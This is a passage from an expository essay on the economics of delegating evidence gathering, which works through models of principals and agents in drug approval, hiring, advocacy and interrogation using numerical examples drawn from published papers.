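Senkov's examples come from American politics. Lyndon Johnson was passionate about his War on Poverty, while Walter Heller, the chairman of his Council of Economic Advisers, had helped design it but argued for frugality. Ronald Reagan nominated Paul Volcker for a second term at the Federal Reserve in 1983, although Volcker had resisted his economic programme. These cases show that leaders sometimes employ people who are less convinced than they are, but not that these leaders chose them for that reason or got better decisions as a result.

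### Managers who overrule a test

Better evidence about the quality of delegated decisions comes from hiring, where firms can see some of what their managers saw. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies 15 firms that employed low-skilled service workers and began giving applicants a job test. Its data cover 131 locations, which introduced the test at different times. Managers saw the test's recommendations but could hire someone else.

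Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the hiring test more often made worse hires on average, judged by how long the workers stayed. If managers overruled the test only because they knew something it didn't cover, perhaps from an interview, those who did so more often should have hired workers at least as good as those hired by managers who followed it. Hoffman and colleagues concluded that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and not only because they know more. The test itself seemed to help, since their working paper reported that people hired with it stayed about 15% longer than people hired without it.

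That leaves open whether the managers wanted to hire particular people or sincerely misjudged them, and by the equivalence result, choices alone can't settle which. The measure of quality may also be incomplete. A manager might accept a higher risk that someone will leave in return for a better worker in the meantime, although the test would then be predicting the wrong thing for the firm's purposes too.

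The study bears only indirectly on how agents gather evidence. The test gave every manager the same kind of evidence without their having to gather it, and managers differed in how much weight they gave it. Hoffman and colleagues' results don't show what managers asked in interviews, whether they looked harder for faults in applicants they disliked, or how soon they decided. A manager who searched thoroughly and then trusted her instincts too much would look the same in these data as one who stopped searching after a good first impression.

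They also can't test the claim that a firm should prefer managers who are less sure. Testing it would require recording what managers believed before they looked for evidence and how much they then looked, and comparing the results with what the firm would have chosen. The evaluation experiment in the section on people comes closer, because it recorded evaluators' first assessments and found that the most biased evaluators were the least likely to ask for more information. But the experimenters didn't assign those first assessments at random.

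## Should the principal limit the agent's authority?

Sometimes an agency can't replace its official with someone less certain and must decide how much freedom to give her. It could reserve the right to take the decision away from her, forbid some decisions, or respond late to her reports. Economists have studied these limits in separate models, and in each model the limit can backfire.

### Taking over the decision

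Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova compare two arrangements. Under complete delegation, the official searches for as long as she likes and then decides. Under flexible delegation, the agency may stop her at any moment and make the decision itself. It sees where she looks and everything she finds, so the two always agree on how likely the drug is to work. But it can't search for itself or tell her where to look.

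I use their payoffs only in this part, where the agency's bonus for rejecting equals the official's bonus Δ for approving.

Even if the agency needn't use its right to step in, the official may search differently if she expects it to. Because she leans towards approval, she gives up on a doubtful drug later than the agency would like and accepts a promising one sooner. The agency can cut the first kind of search short by rejecting the drug, but it can't make her prolong the second. If she looks for proof that the drug works, finding none lowers her confidence, so she has to allow for the agency interrupting her. If she looks for proof that it fails, finding none raises her confidence and moves her away from the point where the agency would step in.

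The theorem covers discount rates of 1 or more and bonuses small enough that the official still searches in the own-biased way. Within this range, the right to interrupt helps the agency at some priors. It hurts the agency at other priors if the bonus is below a cut-off, but never if the bonus is at or above it. The cut-off falls as the discount rate rises, and is about 0.24 at a rate of 1.

With a bonus of 0.2, which is below the cut-off, and a discount rate of 1, the official, left alone, rejects at a belief of 0.24 and approves at 0.68. Between those beliefs, she looks for proof that the drug works if her belief is below 0.44 and for proof that it fails if her belief is above 0.44. The agency would prefer that she reject at 0.32.

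Suppose the prior probability that a drug works is 0.42. An official with unrestricted authority looks for proof that it works, and this search is worth 0.377 to her. If the agency will reject the drug as soon as the probability falls to 0.32, the same search is worth only 0.349 to her. Looking for proof that the drug fails is worth 0.374, so she does that instead and approves the drug if she finds nothing. The table shows the effect of this switch on 100 such drugs.

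| Prior 0.42, bonus 0.2 | Working drugs approved (of 42) | Useless drugs approved (of 58) | Agency's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency promises not to interrupt | 24 | 0 | 0.409 |
| Agency may interrupt | 42 | 19 | 0.385 |
| Agency rejects at once | 0 | 0 | 0.360 |

The agency could still step in after she switches, but it would then have to reject every drug, which is worse for it than letting her continue. So it never steps in, but having the right to do so still leaves it worse off.

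At a prior of 0.28, the agency benefits from the right. Rejecting the drug at once is worth 0.64 to the agency, but the official would keep looking for proof that the drug works, which is worth 0.60.

If the bonus rises to 0.5 and the prior stays at 0.4, as in the first section, an unrestricted official looks for proof of failure and approves the drug if she finds none. This search is worth 0.39 to the agency, while rejecting the drug before she starts is worth 0.70. She can't avoid this rejection by looking for different evidence, because the agency would reject at any belief below 0.43 even if it could run the search itself. When interests differ this much, no other source of evidence would lead the agency to let her continue, so its right to interrupt her has no hidden downside.

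The result for this last case depends heavily on the agency's own bonus. An agency with no bonus, like the one in earlier sections, would get 0.275 from letting the official search and 0.2 from rejecting, so it would not limit her authority.

The theorem's usefulness depends on when the agency has to choose. If it already knows its prior for the drug, it can pick the better arrangement for that drug. Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova give the example of a client asking a financial consultant about a particular stock. An electorate, however, sets the rules for calling a referendum before it knows which questions will come up, so the better rule depends on how often each kind of question arises and how much each matters.

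The promise not to interrupt is also hard to keep. At the prior of 0.42, the agency does better by promising, but if the search goes badly and the belief drops below 0.32, it would gain by interrupting. An official who foresees this will search as if there had been no promise.

The choice stops mattering if searching takes the official enough effort. With a bonus of 0.2 and a discount rate of 1, an effort cost of about 0.33 per unit of time makes her reject doubtful drugs as early as the agency would, so the two arrangements produce the same outcome.

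### Banning the safe option

The right to interrupt a search can only shorten it. If the official searches too little, the agency has to give her a reason to search more, and one way is to make it uncomfortable for her to stay uninformed.

*The Economics of Clear Advice and Extreme Options* (Szalay, 2005) studies an agent who agrees with the principal about which decision is right in every state, but who alone bears the effort of learning the state. Its opening example has three states and three decisions. Recast as drug approval, a drug may work for everyone, for some patients or for nobody, with probabilities 3/8, 1/4 and 3/8. The official can approve it for everyone, approve it for a restricted group, or reject it. The official and the agency each get 0 from the right decision, −4 from a decision one step away, and −16 from approving for everyone a drug that works for nobody or rejecting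 a drug that works for everyone.

If she learns nothing, her best choice is restricted approval, which gives her an average payoff of −3. Learning the truth would raise her payoff to 0, so she will give up as much as 3 to learn it.

If the agency forbids restricted approval, an uninformed official must choose between the two extremes, and either gives her −7 on average. An informed official still chooses correctly when the drug works for everyone or for nobody, but loses 4 in the one case in four where restricted approval would have been best, so she averages −1. The ban lowers the uninformed official's payoff by 4 and the informed official's by only 1, so learning the truth is now worth up to 6 to an official.

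| Official's cost of learning | Agency's payoff, all options allowed | Agency's payoff, restricted approval banned |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3 | 0 (she learns) | −1 (she learns) |
| Between 3 and 6 | −3 (she doesn't) | −1 (she learns) |
| Above 6 | −3 (she doesn't) | −7 (she doesn't) |

The ban helps only in the middle row. If the agency also has to compensate her for her effort, as Szalay assumes, the ban helps only when the cost of learning is between 3 and 4.

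His full model lets the decision be any number in a range, such as a dose. The official chooses her effort, which equals the probability that she learns the best dose. If she fails, she learns nothing. The best rule either leaves her free to choose any dose or removes a band of doses centred on the one she would choose if she learned nothing. It never removes the extremes, because she should be able to choose an extreme dose if she learns that it is best, and forbidding it would give her less reason to find out.

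This is the opposite of the classic advice, which is to forbid extreme choices when the agent already knows the facts but has different preferences.

How wide a band of decisions the agency should remove depends on how much the official cares about being right. Removing decisions does little to make an official who hardly cares try harder, and it is unnecessary for one who cares a great deal. In Szalay's numerical example, the best band covers about 4.5% of the range when every state is equally likely and about 17% when 99% of the probability is at the two ends. If even more of the probability is at the ends, it is best to allow only the two extreme decisions.

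He suggests that this is one reason a judge must either convict or acquit, even when the evidence is unclear. Courts have other reasons for this rule, so the example is more useful as an illustration of how the mechanism might work than as evidence that anyone designed trials this way.

The agency needs to know quite a lot before it can use such a ban. Whitmeyer (2022), in *Making Information More Valuable*, proves that when there are finitely many options, removing some of them cannot make every kind of information more valuable at every prior, except in trivial cases. Suppose the official already knows that the drug works for somebody, and thinks it equally likely to work for everyone or for only some patients. With all three options open, learning which is true saves her an average of 2. With restricted approval banned, she would approve the drug for everyone either way, so learning is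 worth nothing to her, even though the same ban made her want to learn at a different prior. Whitmeyer points out that Szalay's principal knows both the agent's prior and how the agent learns.

Adding an option can also strengthen or weaken an agent's motive to gather information. In Whitmeyer's example, a doctor treating an injured hand can do nothing or put on a cast. If the insurer starts to cover surgery, which is best only when the doctor is confident that the bone is broken and displaced, information becomes at least as valuable as before, whatever she currently believes. If it instead covers gentle exercises, which are tolerable across a wide range of beliefs, she may lose interest in weak evidence because it would not change the treatment.

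For a ban to help, there must also be a safe option to remove. In the model of Ilinov and colleagues, each decision is right in exactly one state and all mistakes are equally bad. They find that banning options never helps a principal who shares the agent's prior. The closest thing to a safe option is the one most likely to be right, and banning it guarantees a mistake whenever it is right. That loss outweighs the gain from extra learning. The same applies to an official who can only approve or reject, since removing either option leaves her nothing to decide.

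### Bans on an official who is biased

Szalay's official wants what the agency wants, but the agent in Ball and Gao's *Benefiting from Bias* (2024) prefers higher decisions than the principal does. The principal observes neither the agent's effort nor whether it succeeded.

Suppose the official sets a maximum dose, the best dose is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 mg, and the agency's loss from a wrong dose is the square of the error. The official always prefers a dose *b* mg higher than the agency does. Without information, the agency would choose 50 mg and the official would choose 50 + *b* mg.

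The best set of permitted doses takes one of three forms, and every one of them excludes the dose she would choose in ignorance:

- A hollow set has a gap around that dose and a cap on high doses. The gap makes ignorance unpleasant, and the cap limits her bias when she knows the answer.
- An interval has only a cap, set below the dose she would choose in ignorance but above the one the agency would choose.
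- A high-point set is an interval plus one isolated dose, higher than either side would want in any state.

When the doses are equally likely, a hollow set is best whenever *b* is 25 or less, however hard it is to learn. The dose the official would choose without learning anything is then below the cap the agency would set if she already knew the answer, so allowing some doses above the gap does little harm. When *b* is between 25 and about 36, the best choice depends on how hard it is to learn. Above that, an ordinary gap is never worthwhile, because the official would use the doses above it too often.

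Under the high-point set, an official who learns that the best dose is close to 100 would choose the isolated dose over the cap, because the cap is far below what she wants. The chance to use that dose gives her a reason to investigate, but she wouldn't choose it without investigating. Ball and Gao show that such a set can be best when learning is very costly, but their proof relies on a specially constructed cost function, and the set is never best in their main numerical example.

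They then ask which official the agency should want. Ideally, it would choose an unbiased one who learns everything at no cost. If no such official is available, a little bias can help, but for a different reason from the one that favoured a less certain official in the last section.

Suppose an unbiased official with complete freedom would find the best dose 81% of the time, which gives the agency an average squared error of about 157. If the agency forbids doses between 38 and 62 mg, she tries harder and finds the best dose 86% of the time. When she fails, she has to choose 38 or 62 mg, although both she and the agency would prefer 50. The average squared error still falls to about 151.

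If the agency instead gives the job to an official with *b* = 2 and also raises the permitted doses by 2 mg, the gap runs from 40 to 64. She faces the same problem as the unbiased official, only 2 mg higher, so she tries just as hard. When she fails, she is indifferent between 40 and 64 and chooses 40, which is nearer to the 50 the agency wants. When she succeeds, her dose is 2 mg higher than the unbiased official's would have been. The agency's average error falls again, to about 149.

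So her bias makes the punishment for ignorance less harmful to the agency, because what hurts her no longer hurts the agency as much. It doesn't make her learn more here. The gain comes first because moving from 38 to 40 mg removes part of a 12 mg error. With squared errors, that is worth more than avoiding a 2 mg error elsewhere, even though she succeeds far more often than she fails.

Ball and Gao prove that a slightly biased official beats an unbiased one if errors cost their square, the states are spread symmetrically around their average, and

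*c*′(*e*₀)/*c*″(*e*₀) > 1 − *e*₀,

where *c* is the cost of effort and *e*₀ is the effort an unbiased official would choose if nothing were off limits. The left side measures how strongly her effort responds to a better reason to learn, and the right side is how often she would fail. With the cost function used in the example, the condition means that she would already find the best dose more than about 63% of the time. If she failed more often than that, the agency would suffer the bad uninformed doses too often for a small gap to be worthwhile.

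Only a small bias is useful. In the same example, the best *b* is never more than about 4.5 mg, whereas delegating to a fully informed official is worthwhile for any *b* below 50 mg. In my example, the gap reduced the error by about 4% and the bias reduced it by another 2%. I therefore doubt that an agency should look for a biased official, but I read the finding as a reason not to reject a slightly biased one.

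### Answering late

In both models with bans, the official uses what she learns to make the decision herself. Sometimes the agency keeps the decision and has to rely on what she reports. *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which can't fully monitor the trials that drug companies run. In that example the company does the learning, but the official can take its role here.

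She learns in private, and learning takes only time. At some unpredictable moment she may find proof that the drug works, or proof that it doesn't. At each moment she tells the agency what she has found, if anything, and she can lie. The agency has committed in advance to when it will approve the drug after each possible report. Approving a useless drug hurts both of them, so she reports proof of failure honestly. They disagree only when she has found nothing. At the start, she would approve the drug at once, while the agency would wait for proof.

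If the agency approved as soon as she claimed to have proof, she would claim it on the first day. A fixed five-day delay would not solve this, because each day she waited to report success would still postpone approval by a full day. The delay has to be shorter for later reports. If a success reported today is approved in five days, and one reported tomorrow is approved four and a half days after that, another day of honest searching postpones approval by only half a day.

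Let τ(*t*) be the date on which the agency approves a drug that she reports as proven at time *t*. Let *p* be her belief after finding nothing, *W* her gain from approving a working drug when a useless one costs her 1, *r* the discount rate, and λ₀ the rate at which proof of failure arrives for a useless drug. She is just willing to go on searching when

(1 − *p*)λ₀ = *r* τ′(*t*)(*pW* − (1 − *p*)).

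The left side is her expected gain from waiting a moment longer, since she may find proof of failure and avoid a loss of 1. The right side is her loss from approving a little later. As long as she would rather approve at once than wait for proof, τ′ is less than 1, so the delay shrinks as time passes.

The agency must also decide what to do if she never reports proof. It may be best to approve the drug at a set deadline, even though nobody has shown that it works. A later deadline means fewer useless drugs are approved, but it also means longer delays for every drug that she proves to work before then, because the earlier incentives depend on what happens at the deadline.

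Take the rates from the illustrations in Escobar and Zhang, and count time in years. Proof arrives after about two and a half months on average for either kind of drug, slightly sooner if the drug works. The discount rate is 3% and the prior is 0.8. Approving a working drug is worth 180 to the official and 4 to the agency, and approving a useless one costs each of them 1. I calculated the agency's payoff under three policies:

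| Agency's policy | What happens | Agency's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every drug at once | a fifth of approved drugs are useless | 3.00 |
| Approve only drugs reported as proven | a success reported on the first day waits 3.6 years | 2.87 |
| Best deadline, about 6.4 months | a success reported on the first day waits 4.9 months | 3.14 |

Under the deadline, the agency waits another 2.6 months to approve a drug if she reports success after three months, but hardly waits at all if she reports it just before the deadline. It approves about 8% of useless drugs. If the agency could see her findings, it could approve each working drug as soon as she had proof, and its payoff would be 3.18, so it loses little here by not seeing them. Insisting on proof gives the agency a lower payoff than not investigating at all, because it would have to hold back good drugs for years to keep her honest.

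This result depends on the official being very eager. Escobar and Zhang prove that a deadline is best when the official, or the agency, gains enough from a working drug relative to the loss from a useless one. When either one's gain is small enough relative to the loss, the agency should set no deadline and wait for proof. The official grows more doubtful as time passes without any finding, until she too would rather wait for proof. From then on, the agency can approve the drug as soon as she reports proof. Escobar and Zhang think the Food and Drug Administration is in this second position, since approving a harmful drug does so much harm. That seems a reasonable reading of the model, but it accounts for sick people who need the drug during the delay only through the discount rate.

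*Delegating Learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, adds a small cost of searching that the agency can't check. Longer searches still require longer delays, but the cost gives the agent an extra reason to stop, which the agency has to account for when it sets the delays.

The scheme fails if the official would want a drug approved even when she knew it was useless. She would then never report failure, so her reports would give the agency no useful information.

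### What the agency can see and promise

The models give different advice mostly because they give the agency different things to look at.

| Model | What the agency sees | What learning costs the official | Promise the agency will want to break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova | where she looks and what she finds | time | not to take over |
| Szalay; Ball and Gao | the final decision, but not her effort or findings | effort | not to allow a banned option that turns out to be right |
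| Escobar and Zhang | only her reports | time | not to approve a proven drug early |

An agency that sees every finding gains nothing from delay, because the official can't pretend to have proof. Without seeing the findings, an agency using flexible delegation wouldn't know when to step in. The agency uses a ban because it can't see how hard the official is trying. It can't order her to try harder, so it makes failure more painful for her. In the other two models, searching takes no effort, and she stops only because she would rather decide now.

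So an agency should first work out which of these situations it faces. An official who reads published trials and files her notes is close to the first row, and a drug company running its own trials is closer to the last. Most real cases are mixtures, and none of these models covers an official who hides both her effort and her findings, can choose between sources, and keeps learning.

Every row also requires the agency to keep a promise that it will later regret. Szalay says his results apply only where the principal can't change the rule after the agent has done the work. He thinks this holds for judges, because nobody changes the law for each trial, and for firms with a reputation to protect. A health agency that bans restricted approval would find it hard to keep the ban after its own official had shown that a drug helps some patients and harms others. If she expects the agency to give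 way, the ban no longer gives her an added reason to investigate.

In all the results above, the agency cannot pay the official according to what she finds or decides. In his main model, Szalay assumes she dislikes income risk so much that bonuses wouldn't change her effort. When he drops that assumption and lets her pay depend on her decision, but not on whether it proved right, the agency docks her pay for choosing the middle option instead of banning it. If the agency could also pay her for being right, and she didn't mind the risk, it would need neither the ban nor the pay cut.

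Payments would also help with private learning if they could go in both directions. Escobar and Zhang note that the agency could then charge the official for each approval, which would remove her eagerness to approve. If the agency could pay her but not charge her, rewarding reports of success would only give her another reason to invent them.

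## Does it help if the agent has to persuade someone?

An agency can also keep the decision for itself and ask the official only for evidence. To get the decision she wants, she then has to change the agency's mind. This gives her a reason to work harder, but also to be selective about the evidence she gathers and reports.

### An adviser with a different opinion

Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, study an adviser who wants the same thing as the decision maker but starts from a different opinion. Suppose an agency has to set the dose of a drug with advice from an official, and each has a loss equal to the square of the error in the dose. The agency's best guess is 50 mg and the official's is 60 mg, each with a standard deviation of 10 mg. The official can try to run a trial, which measures the best dose with an error that also has a standard deviation of 10 mg. Whoever sees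 the result should move to the dose halfway between it and their original guess.

Without a trial, the agency sets the dose at 50 mg. The official expects a loss of 200, of which 100 comes from her own uncertainty and 10² from her belief that the dose is 10 mg too low. She expects a trial to give a result near 60 mg and move the agency to about 55 mg. Her expected loss would then be 75, with 50 from the remaining uncertainty and 5² from the remaining disagreement. The trial would therefore reduce her expected loss by 125. For an official who shared the agency's guess, it would reduce the loss by only 50, because there would be no disagreement to reduce.

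The extra 75 is what Che and Kartik call the persuasion motive. If *d* is the gap between the two guesses and ρ is the weight that a result gets against the original guess (here a half), the motive is worth

*d*² − (1 − ρ)²*d*².

The agency doesn't expect to be persuaded. It thinks the result will be near 50, so each side expects the trial to prove it right.

If the agency let the official set the dose, her choice without a trial would be 60 mg. She would no longer need to persuade anyone, so the trial would be worth 50 to her again. Che and Kartik call this weaker motive to learn complacency. It counts against an influential argument by Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole that giving an agent authority makes him more eager to learn. In Aghion and Tirole's model, both sides agree on what to do if nobody learns anything, so the agent has no default decision to overturn.

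### What she keeps to herself

The official can't falsify a trial result, but she can hide it and say that the trial produced nothing. Trials sometimes do produce nothing, so the agency can't be sure whether she is hiding a result.

Suppose the agency thinks that she obtains a result half the time. Under Che and Kartik's equations, she then hides any result between about 27 and 47 mg. If she reported a result of 40, for example, the agency would set 45 mg, but she would want 50. If she says nothing, the agency allows for the chance that she is hiding a low result and sets about 48.5 mg, which is closer to what she wants. She would report a result of 20, because she would then want only 40 mg and 48.5 would be too high.

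The agency estimates that she hides 37% of the results she gets. But its suspicion also hurts her when she really has nothing to report, because she ends up with 48.5 mg instead of 50. This gives her another reason to find something, and the trial is now worth about 159 to her.

Whether the agency gains from an official who disagrees with it depends on how much extra work that official does. Suppose the cost of effort has the form in Che and Kartik's numerical example, scaled so that this official succeeds half the time. A like-minded official would then succeed 28% of the time. The agency's average squared error is 100 with no adviser, about 86 with the like-minded official and about 80 with the one who disagrees. It would be 75 with a like-minded official who succeeded half the time, so the withholding raises the error by about 5 and the extra effort lowers it by about 11.

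Che and Kartik prove that a small enough disagreement is always better than none. If the gap between the guesses halves, the persuasion motive falls to a quarter, but the loss from hidden results falls to about an eighth, because the official hides fewer results and gains less by hiding each one. The proof doesn't show how much disagreement is best, and it assumes the agency knows the official's opinion. An agency that tends to dismiss surprising results should avoid extreme advisers, who would expect to be ignored and so wouldn't bother to gather evidence.

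### Believing and wanting, again

In the rational inattention model, a bonus and a prior could lead to the same choices, but here they don't. Suppose an official shares the agency's guess of 50 mg but always wants 10 mg more than is best for patients. She expects a loss of 200 without a trial and 150 with one, so the trial is worth 50 to her, as it is to a like-minded official. She has no reason to expect the evidence to move the agency her way.

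Such an official still wants to avoid the agency's suspicion, but the extra effort she makes as a result may not make up for what she hides. In Che and Kartik's numerical example, she is worse for the agency than a like-minded adviser until her bias exceeds about twice the standard deviation of the best decision. An official values the trial more when her preference and her opinion point in the same direction. If the trial's result were public, an official who wants 10 mg more and also expects a result 10 mg higher would value the trial at 225, while one who wants 10 mg more but expects a result 10 mg lower would value it at only 25.

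That conclusion depends on the decision being a matter of degree. When the choice is yes or no, a preference for one outcome can by itself be a strong motive to gather evidence, as Gerardi and Yariv (2007) showed for juries. Suppose the official again gets a bonus of 0.5 for approval, and the small trial is free and its result public. At a prior of 0.4, the agency would reject the drug without evidence. The trial is worth 0.62 to her and 0.4 to the agency, because bad news would only confirm a rejection that was coming anyway. At a prior of 0.7, the agency would approve without evidence, and the trial is worth 0.2 to the agency but only 0.01 to her. So an agency that wants a biased adviser to gather evidence should pick one who dislikes the decision it would make without that evidence.

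### More evidence or different evidence

In Che and Kartik's model, the adviser chooses only how much effort to put into gathering evidence. Ilinov and colleagues suspect that an adviser who could also choose what to learn would acquire "not more, but rather different information" to be persuasive. They don't prove this, but it is easy to construct an example where it happens.

Suppose the official gives a drug a 0.8 chance of working, the agency gives it 0.4, and both want only the right decision. The official can search once, either for proof that the drug works or for proof that it fails, and finds the proof half the time if it exists. If she looks for proof of failure and finds none, the agency's belief rises to 0.57 and it approves the drug. She expects this plan to lead to the right decision 90% of the time. If she looks for proof that the drug works, the agency will reject the drug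 whenever she finds none, and she expects the decision to be right only 60% of the time. So she looks for proof of failure, although the agency expects that plan to give the right decision 70% of the time and the other plan 80%. An official who shared the agency's belief would have looked for proof that the drug works, with the same effort.

Asking for advice also adds nothing in Ilinov and colleagues' own model, where the agent can design any signal he likes, because an official who only recommends a decision learns the same things as one who makes it. Che and Kartik's case for keeping the decision is therefore strongest when there is one obvious study to run and the question is whether anyone will make the effort to run it.

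### Stopping in public

Suppose now that the official can't hide anything, because every result becomes public as soon as she has it. Brocas and Carrillo (2007), in *Influence through ignorance*, show that she still has power just by deciding when to stop gathering evidence. *Too much information?* (2008), a news release about the work, gives the example of a drug company that has to publish all its findings. If early trials show no short-term side effects, the company may decide not to run follow-up trials.

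Suppose an official wants the drug approved whether or not it works. The prior probability that it works is 0.4, and the agency approves it once that probability reaches 0.5. Evidence is free and arrives in small steps. Her best plan is to stop as soon as the belief reaches 0.5, and otherwise to continue until everyone is practically certain that the drug fails. This gives her a 0.4/0.5, or 80%, chance of approval, the most that the *p*/*q* bound allows. If she had to continue until it was known whether the drug works, the agency would approve only 40% of the time, so control over stopping doubles her chance of approval.

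Out of 100 such drugs, the agency approves 80, of which 40 are useless. It makes 60 right decisions, the same number as if it had rejected every drug without seeing any evidence, so the public evidence hasn't improved its accuracy. It can't do better by distrusting her, because it knows everything she knows. When she stops, it can infer only that she is satisfied with the evidence so far.

A middle option may lead her to stop on bad news too. Suppose the agency gives restricted approval when its belief is between 0.3 and 0.6 and full approval above that. If she holds out for full approval, she gets it two-thirds of the time and otherwise gets nothing. If restricted approval is worth more than half as much to her as full approval, she does better to stop when the belief falls to 0.3 and accept restricted approval.

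Her influence shrinks when the agency can investigate for itself. In their working paper, Brocas and Carrillo let the decision maker pay to learn the truth after the other side stops gathering evidence. If this costs the agency 0.2 in our example, it will check any drug whose probability of working is between 0.1 and 0.9. The official would rather avoid a check, so she keeps gathering evidence until the belief is 0.9 or nearly zero. The agency then approves about 44 drugs, only four of them useless, and never pays for a check. Competition between sources also reduces this kind of influence and can sometimes remove it, according to a news release from USC, the economists' university.

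### An applicant and an approving body

In practice, the company that wants approval usually pays for the evidence. In *Research and the Approval Process*, Henry and Ottaviani (2019) split the single decision maker in Wald's problem into a company and an approving body. The company pays for research and gains from approval whatever the true state, the approving body decides, and everyone sees the results. The paper compares three arrangements and loosely matches them to the history of American drug regulation.

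In the first, the company may apply once, and the approving body can only accept or refuse. This resembles the system after 1905, when a council of the American Medical Association could decline to endorse a drug but couldn't ask for more research. The company stops doing research as soon as approval is barely worthwhile for the approving body, like the official who stopped at 0.5.

In the second case, the approving body can always ask for more evidence, a power that the Food and Drug Administration gradually acquired after the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Because it doesn't pay for the research, it keeps asking until more evidence is no longer worth the delay. The company foresees this and abandons doubtful drugs sooner.

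In the third arrangement, the approving body announces its standard before research begins, as the agency could after the 1962 reforms that followed the thalidomide disaster. It should announce a lower standard than the one it would be tempted to insist on later, because a company with less to prove will continue its research for longer after bad news. Henry and Ottaviani show that both sides prefer this to the second arrangement. The agency will want to break this promise too, since it would like to ask for more evidence once the announced standard is met.

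The choice between the first and third arrangements depends on the cost of research. The table shows this for a prior of 0.4, with no discounting. Approving a working drug is worth 1 to the agency and approving a useless one −1, and each approval is worth 0.2 to the company. Moving the belief from 0.5 to either 0.8 or 0.2, as one small trial would, costs the company on average a twelfth of an approval's value to it when research is "cheap", and one and two-thirds times that value when research is "dear".

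| | Drugs approved (of 100) | Useless drugs approved | Company's payoff | Agency's payoff | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap, company applies once | 78 | 39 | 0.145 | 0 | 0.145 |
| Cheap, agency announces a standard of 0.94 | 34 | 2 | 0.033 | 0.300 | 0.333 |
| Dear, company applies once | 55 | 28 | 0.066 | 0 | 0.066 |
| Dear, agency announces a standard of 0.575 | 27 | 11 | 0.016 | 0.040 | 0.056 |

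When research is expensive, the sum is larger if the company controls the timing. A demanding agency then leads companies to drop too many good drugs. In the last row, 25 of the 40 working drugs never reach patients. Henry and Ottaviani conclude that giving the company authority is best for society once research is expensive enough.

However, the sum includes the company's gains, and the agency's own payoff in the first arrangement is always zero. An agency that cares only about patients should therefore never choose that arrangement, whatever research costs. The result is a good reason not to assume that more scrutiny is always better for society, but it gives a principal who discounts the agent's interests no reason to let the agent decide when to stop.

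### Two advocates

An agency could appoint two advisers with opposite slants instead of looking for one with the right slant. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) makes the classic argument for doing so, which is based on how investigators are paid. Suppose nobody can verify how hard an investigator has worked, so the agency can reward him only according to its final decision. The agency approves a drug if it sees only evidence in favour, bans it if it sees only evidence against, and otherwise leaves things as they are.

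Suppose a search for either kind of evidence succeeds 30% of the time. An investigator who makes one search changes the decision 30% of the time. If he makes both, he changes it 42% of the time, because the two findings sometimes cancel out. If he is paid only when the decision changes, the second search raises his chance of a reward by only 12 points. If the agency instead hires one person to argue for approval and another to argue for a ban, and pays each only if the decision goes their way, each search raises the searcher's chance of a reward by 21 points. The single investigator would need a bonus of about 8.3 times the cost of a search, and would collect 3.5 times that cost on average for two searches. The two advocates together would collect twice the cost on average, which just covers their searches. If searches succeeded more than half the time, no reward of this kind could get one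 person to make both.

This argument works even if the advocates don't believe in their side, as long as they are paid to support it and the agency hears both. An advocate who learns that his opponent has already found evidence may give up, because he can then at most bring the decision back to the middle.

Advocates may also have unequal resources. In *The War of Information*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) model two advocates who supply costly public evidence to a voter for as long as either is willing to pay. The advocate with lower costs is more likely to win, and raising that advocate's costs makes the voter better off. In a court, the best burden of proof favours the side for which evidence is more expensive. This suggests that a health agency should demand more evidence from a manufacturer than from a patients' group that opposes it, if evidence is cheaper for the manufacturer.

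In *Information Gatekeepers*, Brocas, Carrillo and the economist Thomas Palfrey tested a contest of this kind in a laboratory. Two adversaries could each pay for public evidence to influence a decision maker. As the theory predicts, people bought more evidence when their own cost was low and when their opponent's was high. They departed from the best strategy in 15% of their choices, mostly by buying too much. They continued 39% of the time when they should have stopped, and stopped 8% of the time when they should have continued. They hardly improved over 40 rounds. The decision maker benefits from the extra buying by getting more evidence than the theory predicts, though this result comes from people with small sums at stake.

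Che and Kartik offer some evidence for their model from outside the laboratory. In a simple regression, US Supreme Court majority opinions tend to be longer when more judges dissent. Che and Kartik take this as a sign that disagreement makes judges work harder to persuade. This is weak support, because a difficult case could produce both a long opinion and a divided court.

### Choosing who asks the questions

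Sometimes the person who holds the evidence has a reason to lie, such as a manufacturer suspected of faking its data. In *Good cop-bad cop*, Ispano and Vida (2022) ask what kind of interrogator a principal should send. The suspect knows whether he is guilty but not how strong the evidence against him is. He can confess or deny, and he is punished if he denies and the evidence shows that he lied. The interrogator then decides whether to accuse him. Everyone on the principal's side wants the truth, but they may disagree about how bad it is to clear a guilty suspect compared with accusing an innocent one.

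Ispano and Vida prove that the best interrogator always weighs the two possible errors, accusing the innocent and clearing the guilty, differently from the principal. Suppose that three-quarters of suspects are guilty, the principal thinks the two errors equally bad, and being caught in a lie costs a suspect as much as he would gain by going free. By their formulas, an interrogator who agrees with the principal accuses an innocent suspect in 5.6% of cases and clears a guilty one in 8.3%. The best interrogator puts a weight of about 0.78 on clearing the guilty, compared with the principal's 0.5. He accuses an innocent suspect in 9.6% of cases and clears a guilty one in 2.1%, so total errors fall from 13.9% to 11.7%. His decisions are too harsh, but more of the guilty confess because suspects expect this.

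A more lenient interrogator is sometimes better. If no guilty suspect would confess to an unbiased interrogator, it may take a very tough one to get any confessions. A principal who is worried enough about accusing the innocent should then send a lenient one instead. Guilty suspects will tell smaller lies, since a small lie is enough to avoid accusation, which makes them easier to distinguish from the innocent.

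The principal does better still by sending a tough interrogator when the evidence is strong and a lenient one when it is weak, without telling the suspect which he is facing. If he knew, he could work out how strong the evidence was. The principal must also not overrule the interrogator afterwards, which is easiest if it never learns the details of the evidence or of what the suspect said. Ispano and Vida point out that recording interrogations or sharing evidence within an organisation can therefore make this kind of delegation less effective, even if these practices are desirable for other reasons.
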